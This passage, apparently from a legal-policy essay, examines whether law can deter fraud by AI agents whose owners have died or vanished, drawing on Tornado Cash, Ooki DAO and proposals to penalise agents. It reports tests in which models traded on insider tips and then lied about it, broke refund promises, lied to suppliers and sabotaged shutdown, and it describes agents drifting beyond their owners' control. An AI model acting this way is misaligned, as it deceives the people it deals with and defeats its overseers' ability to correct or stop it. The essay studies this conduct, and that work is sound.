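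Qu and colleagues accept that no fully self-sovereign agent existed when they wrote in April 2026, but they call such agents a "near-term possibility". They answer the objection about income by arguing that an agent only needs to be profitable in one narrow field and doesn't have to earn all the time. That seems right, and an agent that costs little to keep idle between jobs needs even less income. Their evidence that such agents will exist soon is weaker, since it consists mostly of separate capabilities that different systems have shown at different times.

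Qu and colleagues also describe three ways to divide the money between an agent's developer and its copies. The copies can share one wallet with the developer, keep their own wallets but send the developer part of any surplus, or keep everything. Qu and colleagues expect the first two to appear earlier because developers want to be paid. Those two also create payments that can be traced to a person who made a choice at launch and has something to lose. Criminal law is least able to deter fraud when somebody releases an agent as an experiment and never takes any money from it.

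### When the owner dies

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) is a work of speculative design about what happens to agents whose owners disappear. It centres on a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on the Ethereum blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. Its quotations from bereaved families are also invented. The paper shows how things could go wrong, but it is not evidence that they have.

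In their account, an agent can lose its principal in three ways: the owner dies, the owner loses the secret key, or the agent belongs to an online collective whose members drift away. A blockchain records none of these events, so the wallet keeps paying and the agent keeps working. One of their fictional heirs has a death certificate, a will and a court order, but "no address to serve them to".

The agent then slowly changes. Its memory grows, newer models replace old ones, and nobody notices or corrects what it does. The market rewards whatever brings in money, so after a while the owner's original instructions no longer describe its behaviour. Hu and Fangting call such an agent *feral*, like a domestic cat that has learned to live without people. They add that if it runs out of money, it only freezes until someone tops up its wallet, perhaps decades later. That is true of a program stored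 on a blockchain, but server rental companies usually delete the contents of unpaid servers, so running out of money would permanently end many agents.

The main real-world evidence for this drift comes from Spore.fun. Two of its agents, Adam and Eve, started with identical code, but Adam soon wanted no human involvement in breeding their offspring, while Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the split to two weeks of different conversations on social media. This shows that experience can change what an agent says it wants, but disagreeing about breeding rules is a much smaller change than a newsletter agent taking up fraud.

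An orphaned agent does not have to earn anything if its owner leaves it enough money. At OpenLife's rate of 450 dollars a month, an agent costs 5,400 dollars a year, so 135,000 dollars invested at 4% would keep it running indefinitely (ignoring inflation). A smaller sum would keep it running for less time, but that may be long enough, because an agent with 600 dollars and a dead owner could still contact a great many people in 40 days. Orphaned agents that last a few weeks therefore seem much more likely than ones that last forever.

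Hu and Long's *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, also a work of speculative design, lets visitors to a website draft instructions for an agent that would act for them after death. The agents exist only in simulation, and nobody has activated one. Most requests so far have been modest. One participant wanted an agent to keep retouching their photographs forever, and another wanted one to greet their grandchildren every year at a Chinese festival for honouring ancestors.

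But even deterrence at launch would fail if the agent started only when its owner died. The man who launched a fraudulent agent in January and died in June had several months in which to fear the police, whereas someone whose agent starts after his death has to fear them only while preparing it, before there are any victims to complain. He would need an unusual motive, since he could never spend the money. He might want to enrich his heirs, who would have to explain where the money came from, or to keep spreading his political views. The second motive would suit an influence operation better than a fraud, and criminal law does little to deter influence operations anyway.

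### Whether agents told to make money commit fraud

An agent that outlives an honest owner will commit fraud only if it starts doing so on its own. Tests show that models can do this, but not how often they would.

*An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users* (Hogg, 2023) describes an early demonstration by Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI for deception. Apollo put the model GPT-4 in charge of trading for a fictional company under financial pressure. The model received a tip about a coming merger and a reminder that trading on such information was illegal. Without being told to break the law or lie, it traded on the tip and then denied having used it.

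Vending-Bench 2, a newer test from Andon Labs, is closer to running a business. A model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with 500 dollars and instructions to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about 8,000 dollars, a record at the time. It had also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and had lied to suppliers to get better prices. A human shopkeeper who did this regularly would be committing petty fraud. But the instructions practically encouraged ruthlessness, and Andon saw signs that the model knew the business was not real. The examples show what the model was willing to do under those conditions, but they don't show how often it would cheat real customers.

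OpenLife offers some evidence to the contrary. Its agents dealt with real people and real money, and the researchers had removed a default instruction not to seek resources or preserve themselves. Masumori and colleagues still saw no harmful escalation or attempts to seize resources. If anything, the agents were gullible. One accepted a password-like key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it, though another identified a scam job site and warned the rest.

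This evidence is encouraging but weak, as the researchers say, because humans watched the agents and could halt them. The financial pressure was also brief, because after 9 May an agent that earned nothing still received 15 dollars the next day. In an earlier simulation by two of the same researchers, agents short of resources sometimes attacked their competitors instead of doing their assigned tasks.

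The choice of model may affect an agent's behavior more than the pressure it is under. A startup ran five simulated societies, each controlled by a different model, and counted the crimes. Angelo (2026) reports in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* that the society run by Grok committed 180 crimes and died out within four days. *Emergence World* (aigovernancelead), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports no crimes in 16 days for Claude's society and 683 in 15 days for Gemini's. Grok and Gemini therefore had almost the same daily rate, about 45 crimes, although Grok's society collapsed and Gemini's survived. The crimes were thefts, assaults and arsons in a game where the agents were not trying to earn a living, so the counts are weak evidence about fraud. But they suggest that the choice of model can make a large difference, and the deployer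 makes that choice at launch, when the law can still influence it.

Even if most agents stay honest, the dishonest ones may be more likely to survive. Suppose that people launch 1,000 self-funding agents, 50 of which eventually turn to fraud. If 2% of the honest agents and half of the dishonest ones cover their costs, 19 honest and 25 dishonest agents survive. These figures are invented, but dishonest agents will survive at a higher rate whenever fraud pays much better than honest work and nobody intervenes. Qu and colleagues think that training models to respect the law can reduce this risk but not remove it.

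### The sceptical reply

A person launched every one of these agents, all of them buy computing from somebody, and most would soon run out of money. Sceptics can cite these facts, but not all of them are relevant to deterrence.

The threat of punishment can deter people from launching agents to commit fraud, and a law against careless supervision could push honest owners to arrange for someone to take over their agents. Qu and colleagues reply that experimenters, ideologues and criminals may ignore such a law, particularly when launching an agent is cheap. Most laws are ignored by some people, and a rule that only careful people obey would still prevent many agents from being left without an owner by accident.

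The strongest point is that agents depend on suppliers. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, observes that humans sell agents the computing, hardware and energy they need, for human money and through channels that legal authorities can observe. Spore.fun had the most elaborate protection against interference of any project described here, yet it still depended on X, Phala and a trading site. A supplier can cut an agent off, and a court may be able to freeze its money, whether or not anyone is guilty.

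Cutting an agent off incapacitates it but does not deter its absent owner. However, the threat of prosecution can deter suppliers from serving the agent, even when its owner is dead, because suppliers are companies with directors and bank accounts. A host that rents a server to an unknown customer has usually committed no crime. If the police then show the host what the agent is doing and the host keeps taking the money, it starts to look like a knowing accessory.

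This depends on someone noticing the fraud and tracing it to a supplier within the law's reach. Pearson concedes that some providers will not comply and that an agent might run on privately owned hardware. An agent left running on a dead owner's home computer would probably last only until the family stopped paying for the electricity, so an uncooperative host abroad is the more serious problem. The operator of that hosting company is a familiar kind of out-of-reach principal, despite never having met the agent's owner.

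Bankruptcy should remove most honest ownerless agents fairly quickly, but it is much less likely to remove an agent that has found a profitable fraud or has a rich and generous owner.

Qu and colleagues argue that centralised control can make self-sovereign agents rarer but cannot rule them out, and that even rare ones could do great harm, as early computer viruses and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) did. The comparison only partly supports their case, because botnets have generally had human operators, and police have arrested some of them.

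### What would count as a true orphan committing fraud

An investigator who wanted to show that an orphaned agent had committed fraud would have to establish that:

- real people lost money because the agent deceived them;
- the agent chose its own deceptions, unlike an old scam website that nobody has taken down;
- its principal had died, disappeared or lost control before the fraud began;
- no other person was directing it or collecting the proceeds.

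None of the agents described so far meets all four conditions. Spore.fun, Truth Terminal and OpenLife had known people in charge, and no one has shown that any of them defrauded anybody. The agents in the 2026 break-ins acted without their owners' knowledge, but the owners were large companies that stopped them.

The third condition separates a true orphan from a fraudster's agent that kept running after he died. A death certificate and the agent's logs might be enough to tell the two apart.

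The last condition is much harder to prove. Untouched money in a wallet suggests that nobody is collecting it, but a patient thief would also leave it there. For several days in February 2026, the agent MJ Rathbun looked as though it might have no owner, until its deployer wrote to Shambaugh. If the deployer had stopped the agent without writing to anyone, outsiders could not have told whether it had a hidden owner or none.

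It is hard to conclude much from the lack of a confirmed case among these projects, because a victim of an orphaned agent would report what looked like an ordinary online scam, and the police would look for a human scammer. In England and Wales, the investigation would probably end without identifying a suspect, as 12,552 fraud investigations did in the year to March 2025.

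## Tornado Cash and Ooki DAO: how courts have treated software that nobody claims to control

Judges and regulators have already dealt with software that kept running after its makers gave up control of it. The two best-known American disputes concern cryptocurrency programs rather than AI agents. Tornado Cash hides where people's cryptocurrency came from, and Ooki DAO ran an unregistered trading platform. In both disputes, officials wanted the software stopped but nobody admitted to being in charge of it, which is the problem an AI agent with no reachable owner would raise.

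Tornado Cash and Ooki DAO both ran on Ethereum, a *blockchain*, which is a public record of transactions that many independent computers maintain together. A *smart contract* is a program stored on a blockchain that carries out transactions automatically when somebody triggers it. Nobody can change or remove an *immutable* contract, not even the people who wrote it. A *decentralised autonomous organisation* (DAO) is a group of people, often anonymous, who run a shared project by voting with digital tokens.

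### How Tornado Cash worked

Ethereum's payment records are public, so anyone who learns who owns an account can follow the owner's money. Tornado Cash is a *mixer*, which makes the money hard to trace. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, described the process in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). A user pays, say, 100 ether (Ethereum's currency) into a pool, receives a secret password, and later uses it to withdraw 100 ether to a different account. If the pool has only one user, the link between the two accounts is obvious. With five users, an observer has a one-in-five chance of guessing the link correctly, and with thousands, almost no chance.

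The new account has to pay a transaction fee, and a user who sent it ether to cover the fee would reveal the link between their accounts. Third parties called relayers therefore pay the fee and deduct it from the withdrawal, along with a charge of their own. Most withdrawals through relayers also produce a payment to holders of the project's TORN token who have locked it into a voting contract. If each of these three amounts were 1 ether, a user who deposited 100 ether would get back 97.

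A group of developers, including Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov, put the contracts on Ethereum in 2019. They could change the pools until 2020, when they gave up that power in a public ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, and at least 20 contracts became immutable. The developers could still alter or disconnect other parts of the system, such as the register of relayers, but no one could close a pool.

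### The sanctions and *Van Loon*

In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, on its sanctions list because the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation, had laundered stolen cryptocurrency through it. The listing covered the project's website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address. Americans could no longer lawfully use the mixer. The Treasury did not claim that North Korea owned or controlled Tornado Cash.

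Six Tornado Cash users challenged the sanctions and lost in the district court, but the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision in November 2024. The sanctions statute lets the president block "any property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The judges reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep other people out. They concluded that Tornado Cash's immutable pools are not property because nobody can keep others from using them.

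The Treasury replied that its regulations define property to include "contracts of any nature" and "services of any nature". The judges answered that people can own everything on the list, and that the pools were in any case neither contracts nor services. The Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools, much as an inventor profits from a patent. But the fees came through the register of relayers, which was not immutable, and the Treasury had no evidence that any foreign national collected them.

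The sanctions had not stopped North Korea's Lazarus Group, because the pools kept working for anyone with an internet connection. The threat of punishment mainly affected people inclined to obey the law, such as the plaintiff Tyler Almeida, who used Tornado Cash to hide a donation to Ukraine's war effort from Russian hackers. The sanctions may still have hurt the Lazarus Group indirectly, because a pool hides its users less well when fewer people use it. If sanctions drove away 80 of a pool's 100 users, an observer's chance of guessing which deposit a withdrawal came from would rise from 1% to 5%.

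The ruling is narrow. It interprets a 1977 statute, which the judges suggested Congress might update, and does not protect code that somebody can still change. The Treasury nevertheless lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025.

### The prosecutions of Storm and Pertsev

Nobody could close the pools, but authorities could still arrest the developers. Dutch investigators detained Pertsev in August 2022, and American prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov a year later. Semenov, a Russian national, did not stand trial with Storm.

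Storm faced three charges in New York: conspiring to launder money, to evade sanctions, and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. According to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*, prosecutors alleged that he knowingly helped criminals conceal over a billion dollars and kept operating Tornado Cash after the Treasury sanctioned it. When the Treasury imposed the sanctions, he had been unable to change the pools for two years, so the sanctions charge had to concern the parts of Tornado Cash outside the pools.

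In August 2025, after a four-week trial, the jury convicted Storm on the unlicensed business charge, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors had already dropped the claim that he should have registered the business, but kept the claim that it moved money he knew to be criminal. The conviction therefore depends on his knowledge of that money as well as on the software he built.

The jury could not agree on the other two charges, which together carry up to 40 years in prison. In early 2026 prosecutors asked the judge to schedule a retrial on them for October, according to CryptoPotato's *DOJ Pushes for Retrial of Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm*. At the time, she had not ruled on Storm's request to overturn the conviction for lack of evidence, and he was free on $2 million bail.

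The Dutch court went further, convicting Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentencing him to five years and four months in prison. He had argued that he could not stop criminals from using the pools. The judges answered that the pools worked as he and his colleagues had designed them, and that he could have built in a way to act against abuse. Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 he left custody under electronic monitoring to prepare his case.

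### Ooki DAO

Ooki DAO's platform let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. A company called bZeroX launched it in 2019. Its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, had administrator keys that let the company change the code, suspend trading and control the funds in the contracts. In August 2021 they handed the keys to a DAO, whose members voted on how to use them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates this kind of trading in the United States, alleged that the founders gave up the keys to make the business "enforcement-proof".

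On 22 September 2022 the CFTC announced a $250,000 settlement with the company and its founders and sued the DAO. It then had to deliver the legal papers to a defendant with no address, no officers and mostly anonymous members. It put them in the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in the online forum. Judge William Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this method in his *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022). Members had discussed the lawsuit on the forum and voted on how to respond, so the DAO knew about it. As a precaution, he also made the CFTC serve the papers on Bean and Kistner, who still held tokens.

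Four outside organisations, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, filed arguments against the CFTC. Some said that a DAO is a technology and that suing it was like trying to hold the internet liable. Orrick disagreed, because people had controlled this platform through its keys. The platform was breaking federal law, he wrote, "and someone must be responsible." He treated the token holders as an *unincorporated association*, which in California means two or more people who join by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose, where fairness requires a court to recognise the group. The members had all chosen to hold a token that let them help govern the business, and it made no difference whether they voted.

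The words "common lawful purpose" could make it harder to sue a DAO for fraud. California courts have refused to treat street gangs as unincorporated associations because their purpose is criminal. Orrick thought Ooki DAO was different, since running an exchange is legal for anyone who follows the rules. A court might treat a DAO that existed only to defraud people more like a gang. But the federal definition does not require a lawful purpose, and Orrick noted that the CFTC could have relied on it to sue under federal law anyway.

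Nobody came to court to defend Ooki DAO, and anyone who did would have identified themselves as able to speak for it. In June 2023 Judge Orrick therefore gave judgment by default, accepting the CFTC's factual claims because no defendant had contested them. *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations. It also permanently banned the DAO from continuing the violations and required the removal of its website. According to The Block's *CFTC wins Ooki DAO case* (2023), the removal order applied to any US company that provided the DAO with web hosting or domain names.

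The CFTC (2023) called the result a "sweeping victory", but it is unclear whether anyone paid. Orrick described the penalty as "sufficient as a deterrent", but six months earlier he had doubted whether the CFTC could make individual token holders hand over money from the DAO's treasury, because no one had alleged that any of them controlled it. Unless the CFTC could seize the treasury, payment depended on mostly anonymous people voting to send the money. The website order was easier to enforce, since a hosting company has an address and something to lose. But taking down a website leaves the smart contracts on Ethereum, and people who know how can still use them directly.

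Legal experts told Blockworks that the default judgment also has limited weight as a precedent (*Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*). Lawsuits by victims may be a greater risk to token holders. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a separate suit in California, users who had lost money in a hack argued that the token holders were business partners. In March 2023, a federal judge let them pursue the claim. If it succeeded, the holders could be personally liable for the business's debts.

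### Who could still respond to a threat

Legal action in these disputes got results when it targeted people and companies that had written the software, held votes in the organisation that ran it, or merely supplied its website. An AI agent has rough equivalents of all three groups.

| In the two disputes | Closest equivalent for an AI agent | Who can still respond to a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable pool | Published copies of an open-weight model | Only people who hold or use particular copies |
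| Administrator keys | Password or kill switch | Whoever holds it |
| Relayers | Companies that sell the agent its model or computing | Those companies |
| Website | Site and accounts through which the agent reaches victims | The host or platform |

The comparison shows that most agents are easier to stop than a Tornado Cash pool. Once a pool is on Ethereum, nobody has to rent a server for it, because its users pay for each transaction. An agent still depends on a host and usually on money, and money is property even if nobody has come forward to claim it. *Van Loon* would therefore give little protection to an agent's server or wallet. (Freezing the money is a separate subject.)

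The Ooki judgment does not help against an agent that nobody owns, because an association needs at least two people. It would be more useful if an online collective launched an agent and then lost interest in it. On Orrick's reasoning, members who had stopped voting would still belong to the association as long as they held their tokens. The CFTC also did not have to prove intent to cheat, because running the platform without registration and customer checks was enough. Such rules might therefore reach blameless principals, though this case produced only civil penalties.

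### Releasing an agent and giving up control of it

Suppose a programmer builds a general-purpose agent to do office work, publishes it, and deliberately destroys the only password that could stop it. Six months later, the agent begins to defraud people. The Tornado Cash prosecutions are weak precedents for convicting him.

Storm's conviction concerned money that he allegedly knew was criminal, and he was still involved with the system at the time. The programmer did nothing after January, and in January he knew of no fraud. Criminal law normally requires the guilty mind to exist at the time of the act, so learning about the fraud in August would not make the release a crime.

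A prosecutor could instead argue that the programmer committed a crime by doing nothing in August. In the English case *R v Miller*, a squatter fell asleep while smoking, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. In 1983 the House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger and then did nothing about it. The programmer might similarly have a duty to warn the agent's host or the police, even though he could not switch it off himself. But recklessness was enough to convict Miller, while fraud requires knowledge or intention, and the programmer could stay silent about a fraud without wanting it to succeed.

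The Dutch court's reasoning would be more useful to a prosecutor, because the court held Pertsev responsible for leaving out any means of control. That reasoning fits an unstoppable scam program very well but an office agent less well. A Tornado Cash pool does the same thing every time, and its makers knew exactly what it would do, whereas an office agent that turns to fraud is no longer working as its maker designed it.

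Giving up control of software could protect it from sanctions, but could also help to show that the person who released it meant to evade the law. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) points to the distinction *Van Loon* drew between code its operators can modify and code that no one can. Developers who are worried about sanctions now have a reason to make their contracts immutable. In the Ooki case, however, Judge Orrick cited the transfer of control, along with the continuing violations, as a reason to expect more violations by the DAO and grant a permanent ban.

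### Writing software or running a service

Storm's supporters say the government is punishing him for publishing lawful software that other people misused. In a post quoted by CryptoPotato, he says he faces prison "For a protocol I don't control. For transactions I never touched." The argument has some force, because many people use mixers for ordinary privacy. The Fifth Circuit noted that nearly a quarter of the funds sent to mixers in 2022 were linked to money laundering, which is a large share but leaves about three-quarters with no known link. The Turkish report *ABD savcıları Roman Storm için 2026'da yeniden yargılama istedi* says the industry has provided millions of dollars for his defence, and that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin is among those who see such tools as protection against the exploitation of personal data.

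The reply is that these defendants ran a service, or at least helped to run one. That is clearest in the case of Bitcoin Fog, another mixer. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction of its operator, Roman Sterlingov, and found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. Identifying an operator like him is the ordinary problem of a hidden principal, and it doesn't require deciding whether writing code can be a crime.

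Storm's case is less clear because he wrote the code and, according to prosecutors, also ran a business around it. The jury convicted him on the charge most directly about running a business, which fits the reply. The jurors could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions charges, but this supports neither side, since a deadlocked jury gives no reasons.

The distinction can also disadvantage developers who want to behave responsibly. Someone who keeps fixing a program and monitoring its use looks more like an operator, and learns more about its misuse, than someone who publishes it and does no further work on it. If prosecutors rely only on continued involvement, the developer of an AI agent might be legally safer abandoning it. A safe way to report misuse, or a duty to keep some means of stopping the agent, would reduce the incentive to abandon it.

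American enforcement policy has become more favourable to developers. In an April 2025 memo, Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, wrote that the Justice Department was "not a digital assets regulator" and would not target mixers for what their users did. In a speech that August, Matthew Galeotti promised that the department would not approve new charges of knowingly transmitting criminal money where software was truly decentralised and the developer had no custody or control of users' assets. A later government report to Congress acknowledged that lawful users can rely on mixers for financial privacy, according to CryptoPotato.

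These statements did not end the Storm case, and prosecutors asked to retry him after both of them. A department can also withdraw a policy without any change in the law, so a developer who releases software today cannot be sure the policy will still apply when someone misuses the software. While the American policy lasts, a developer who gives up all control of a cryptocurrency program has less reason to fear prosecution in the United States. The Dutch judges, by contrast, held Pertsev's lack of control against him because he had helped to design the program that way.

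## Proposals to penalise the agent itself

In the Tornado Cash and Ooki disputes, the threats that worked targeted people and companies. If an agent has no reachable principal, the law might instead threaten the agent. Krook's tally showed that no court can convict an agent under current law, but several legal scholars have asked whether that should change. They suggest that an agent built to make money might avoid an act likely to cost it money, and they don't assume that software feels fear or shame.

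### What makes an AI crime "hard"

*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) coins the term "hard AI crime" for cases in which a machine in effect commits a crime and nobody can identify a person who acted with a guilty mind. The article opens with an easier case, in which the people behind the program were easy to find. In 2015 an art project called Random Darknet Shopper gave a program 100 dollars in bitcoin a week to spend on an online marketplace, and the program bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, then returned everything except the drugs. It would have been a hard case if developers had built the program to buy necessities for student rooms, and it had learned to shop more widely and ordered Ecstasy in a way they could not reasonably have foreseen.

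Abbott and Sarch think that nearly all AI crimes can be traced to somebody's wrongdoing. They give three reasons why a crime might not be: the culprit is unidentified, so many people contributed that no court could sensibly untangle their roles, or each person's carelessness was too slight to count as a crime. They largely set aside unidentified culprits, because that problem exists without AI. They therefore say little about hidden principals.

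Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) define the category more narrowly in *'Hard AI Crime'*. The agent must choose how to pursue a goal, with no human taking part in its decisions. The people who built and deployed it must not have intended the crime or been reasonably able to foresee it. If the offence requires a particular purpose, the agent must have acted for that purpose.

They contrast this with the case of Navinder Sarao, who used a trading program to *spoof* American markets from his parents' house in Britain. Spoofing means placing large orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can accept, so that other traders mistake them for real demand and the price moves. Nerantzi and Sartor blame his spoofing for the "flash crash" of 2010, which caused losses of about a trillion dollars in 20 minutes, though other accounts give him a smaller part in it. The program left a digital trail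 that led the authorities to Sarao, and because it had followed his instructions, the intention to deceive was his. If a self-learning program told only to maximise profit discovered spoofing for itself, the same trail would lead to an owner who had intended nothing illegal.

Placing and cancelling orders is legal in itself, but the intention behind it can make it the crime of spoofing. Nerantzi and Sartor therefore have to show that a program can intend something. They point out that criminal law treats people as intending the means they choose, as well as the end. On this view, a program that chooses spoofing as a means to profit intends to spoof. By the same reasoning, an agent told to bring in investors intends to deceive them if it chooses to do so by lying. Nerantzi and Sartor do not think this makes the program guilty, because guilt also requires an ability to respond to moral reasons.

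A hard AI crime in this sense has a blameless principal. The newsletter agent that turned to fraud after its honest owner died would qualify if the owner could not have foreseen the fraud.

### From blame to deterrence

Nerantzi and Sartor argue that lawyers who try to assign blame for a crime by an AI agent have two unattractive options. They can relax the requirement of guilt, so that courts can convict the machine or its innocent owner. Or they can accept that nobody will be punished and leave the matter to civil claims and regulators, whose sanctions may cost less than the crime brings in.

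One proposal would create a separate system of penalties for AI agents, outside criminal law, solely to deter. The people behind an agent would still face prosecution if they were at fault.

These proposals draw on Becker's theory of deterrence, which assumes that offenders weigh the expected punishment against the gain. Critics object that real offenders do not calculate this way, and that it is wrong to punish people merely to influence behaviour, which Hegel compared to threatening a dog with a stick. Nerantzi and Sartor reply that neither objection applies to a machine that is built to calculate and has no moral rights. They call such a machine a *machina economica*, after *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory.

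A machina economica predicts the results of each possible action, converts them into a common unit such as money, and chooses the action with the highest expected value. For example, a sales agent that values each percentage point of market share at 2,000 euros will turn down a price rise worth 20,000 euros if it expects to lose 15 points, which are worth 30,000. The agent counts a legal penalty as another cost in the same calculation.

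People seem to respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity. A machina economica, which weighs a penalty by multiplying its probability by its size, would respond equally to both. It would treat a 10% chance of losing 100 dollars the same as a 1% chance of losing 1,000. Becker's policy of rare but heavy penalties, which is cheap to enforce but works poorly on people, ought to work on such a machine.

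### How large the penalty has to be

Nerantzi and Sartor illustrate the calculation with a trading agent that can either manipulate the market or trade lawfully. Manipulation earns it 10 units. If somebody detects the manipulation, the agent keeps the 10 but loses 2 through damage to its reputation. Lawful trading earns 2 either way.

| Agent's choice | If detected (probability 0.2) | If undetected (probability 0.8) | Expected value |
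|---|---|---|---|
| Trade lawfully | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Manipulate, no penalty | 8 | 10 | 9.6 |
| Manipulate, penalty of 100 | −92 | 10 | −10.4 |

Without a penalty, the agent manipulates because it expects to gain 9.6 from manipulation and only 2 from lawful trading. With a penalty of 100 for detected manipulation, it would expect to lose 10.4 by manipulating, so it trades lawfully.

A penalty of 100 is more than this agent needs. If $S$ is the penalty and $p$ the probability of detection, lawful trading is the better choice when

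$$p(8 - S) + (1 - p) \times 10 < 2$$

which rearranges to

$$S > \frac{8}{p} - 2$$

To deter the agent, the penalty must exceed 38 units if the chance of detection is 20%, 398 if it is 2%, and about 1,776 if it is 0.45%, the rate at which police in England and Wales charge recorded frauds. A penalty of 100 units stops deterring the agent once the chance of detection falls below about 7.8%.

Nerantzi and Sartor want a penalty larger than both the harm done and the offender's gain, but not an unlimited one. An agent may occasionally be right to break a rule, for example in an emergency, and an enormous penalty would prevent that. The authorities might also penalise the wrong agent. These are good reasons to limit the penalty, but when detection is rare, only a very large penalty will deter. Manipulation is worth 8 units more than honest trading, and at a 2% chance of detection the penalty has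 to be nearly 50 times that extra gain.

### An agent built to ignore penalties

An agent takes penalties into account only if somebody has built or trained it to. Nerantzi and Sartor would require deployers to install a mechanism that makes the agent either weigh expected penalties or obey the law outright. An honest deployer might comply, but a fraudster would leave the penalties out or let the agent use its real chance of being caught, which may be tiny. The proposal therefore depends first on deterring a human, the deployer, when the agent is launched. Nerantzi and Sartor leave open whether a deployer who installs no such mechanism should be criminally liable.

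Whether a penalty deters an agent also depends on whose losses the agent counts. Nerantzi and Sartor base their calculations on a purely selfish machine, meaning one that pursues only its user's interests. A fine deters such a machine because the user would be poorer. If the user has died, a fine on his estate may no longer affect anything the agent is trying to achieve. A penalty could then deter the agent only if the agent valued the money in its own wallet, as a self-funding agent might.

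Most current agents run on language models, which have no built-in utility function to which a legislature could add a penalty. Nerantzi and Sartor acknowledged in 2024 that machinae economicae were still rare and mostly confined to laboratories and universities. A language model picks up its habits from several rounds of training, and its behaviour also depends on instructions from its provider and user and on whatever it comes across while working. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib describe these influences as "vague, uncertain, and rife with conflicts".

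They nevertheless think that such agents respond to incentives. An agent will switch tools if one is too slow, and they expect it to respond to legal penalties in much the same way. Their online simulation lets readers change the legal payoffs and see how language models react. But a model that responds to a payoff stated in its prompt may not respond to a fine that might arrive months later, and only if someone traces the fraud.

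The evidence from tests is mixed. The GPT-4 trader in Apollo's demonstration and one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face both went ahead despite signs that they were breaking rules. Neither faced a stated penalty itself, so these cases show only that knowing a rule may not be enough to stop an agent from breaking it.

In experiments by Palisade Research, which Arbel and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged an attempt to shut it down in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instructions told it to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to be shut down. An agent with a stable utility function should respond similarly to both instructions. A legislature can hardly calculate the exact fine that will deter an agent whose behaviour changes with such small differences in wording.

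### An agent with too little to lose

Even if an agent takes penalties into account and values its own money, it cannot lose more than it has. If the trading agent in the example holds 20 units, a court that catches it can take those 20 and the 10 it gained by manipulation. This total of 30 is less than the 38 needed to deter it. Manipulation still has an expected value of 3.6, compared with 2 for lawful trading, so the agent manipulates. Raising the official penalty to 1,000 units would not change this, because the agent is judgment-proof and could still lose only 30.

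The agents in the OpenLife experiment started with $600. If such an agent had a 5% chance of losing its savings for a fraud, its expected loss would be $30. Any fraud that brought in over $30 more than honest work would then be worth trying, leaving aside the small chance that a court would also take the proceeds.

The law can imprison human offenders who have no money. The closest equivalent for an agent is permanent shutdown, which takes away everything it might have earned or done later. That could be a serious threat to an agent with a profitable honest business. A self-funding agent that is running out of money, such as one with savings for 40 days and no paying customers, has much less to lose because it will soon stop running anyway. It also has the most to gain from fraud, so the threat of shutdown is weakest for the agents most likely to need dishonest income.

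### Punishing the agent to influence people

The philosopher Peter Asaro had objected to punishing AI on the ground that it would not respond to punishment. Abbott and Sarch accepted in 2019 that this was probably true of AI as people then operated and envisioned it, but they argued that convicting an AI system could still deter the people who develop, own or use such systems. If a court orders a system destroyed, its owner loses the income from it, and other owners have a reason to be more careful.

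They also thought victims might feel vindicated when a court officially condemned what had happened to them. The legal scholar Christina Mulligan goes further and argues that people harmed by robots may need revenge against the robots.

Abbott and Sarch do not think the usual objection, that a machine cannot have a guilty mind, rules out punishment. Courts already convict corporations, which have no minds apart from those of the people in them, and some offences require no proof of a guilty mind. Gabriel Hallevy, perhaps the best-known supporter of punishing AI, sees no substantive legal difference between convicting a corporation and convicting an AI system.

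Abbott and Sarch find the idea of punishing an AI coherent but conclude that it isn't justified. They argue that it would require radical changes to the law, and that it could confuse the public about what guilt means and encourage demands for AI rights. Modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps with wider civil liability, could achieve much the same benefits with fewer drawbacks.

That conclusion is convincing for a blameless owner who is alive and within reach, because a legislature can give him new duties and victims can sue him. It is less convincing when there is no such person. Abbott and Sarch do ask who should be liable if a program has no owners or users, but the reforms they prefer still require a person who can be prosecuted or sued.

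Destroying the agent can hurt an owner who is never identified, because he loses whatever it was earning for him. If he expects that loss, it may deter him from launching the agent, although he can start another. An owner who has died, or who never wanted money from the agent, loses nothing. The authorities could also destroy a fraudulent agent to protect the public without convicting it, so a criminal trial would add little except official condemnation.

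### Copies and twins

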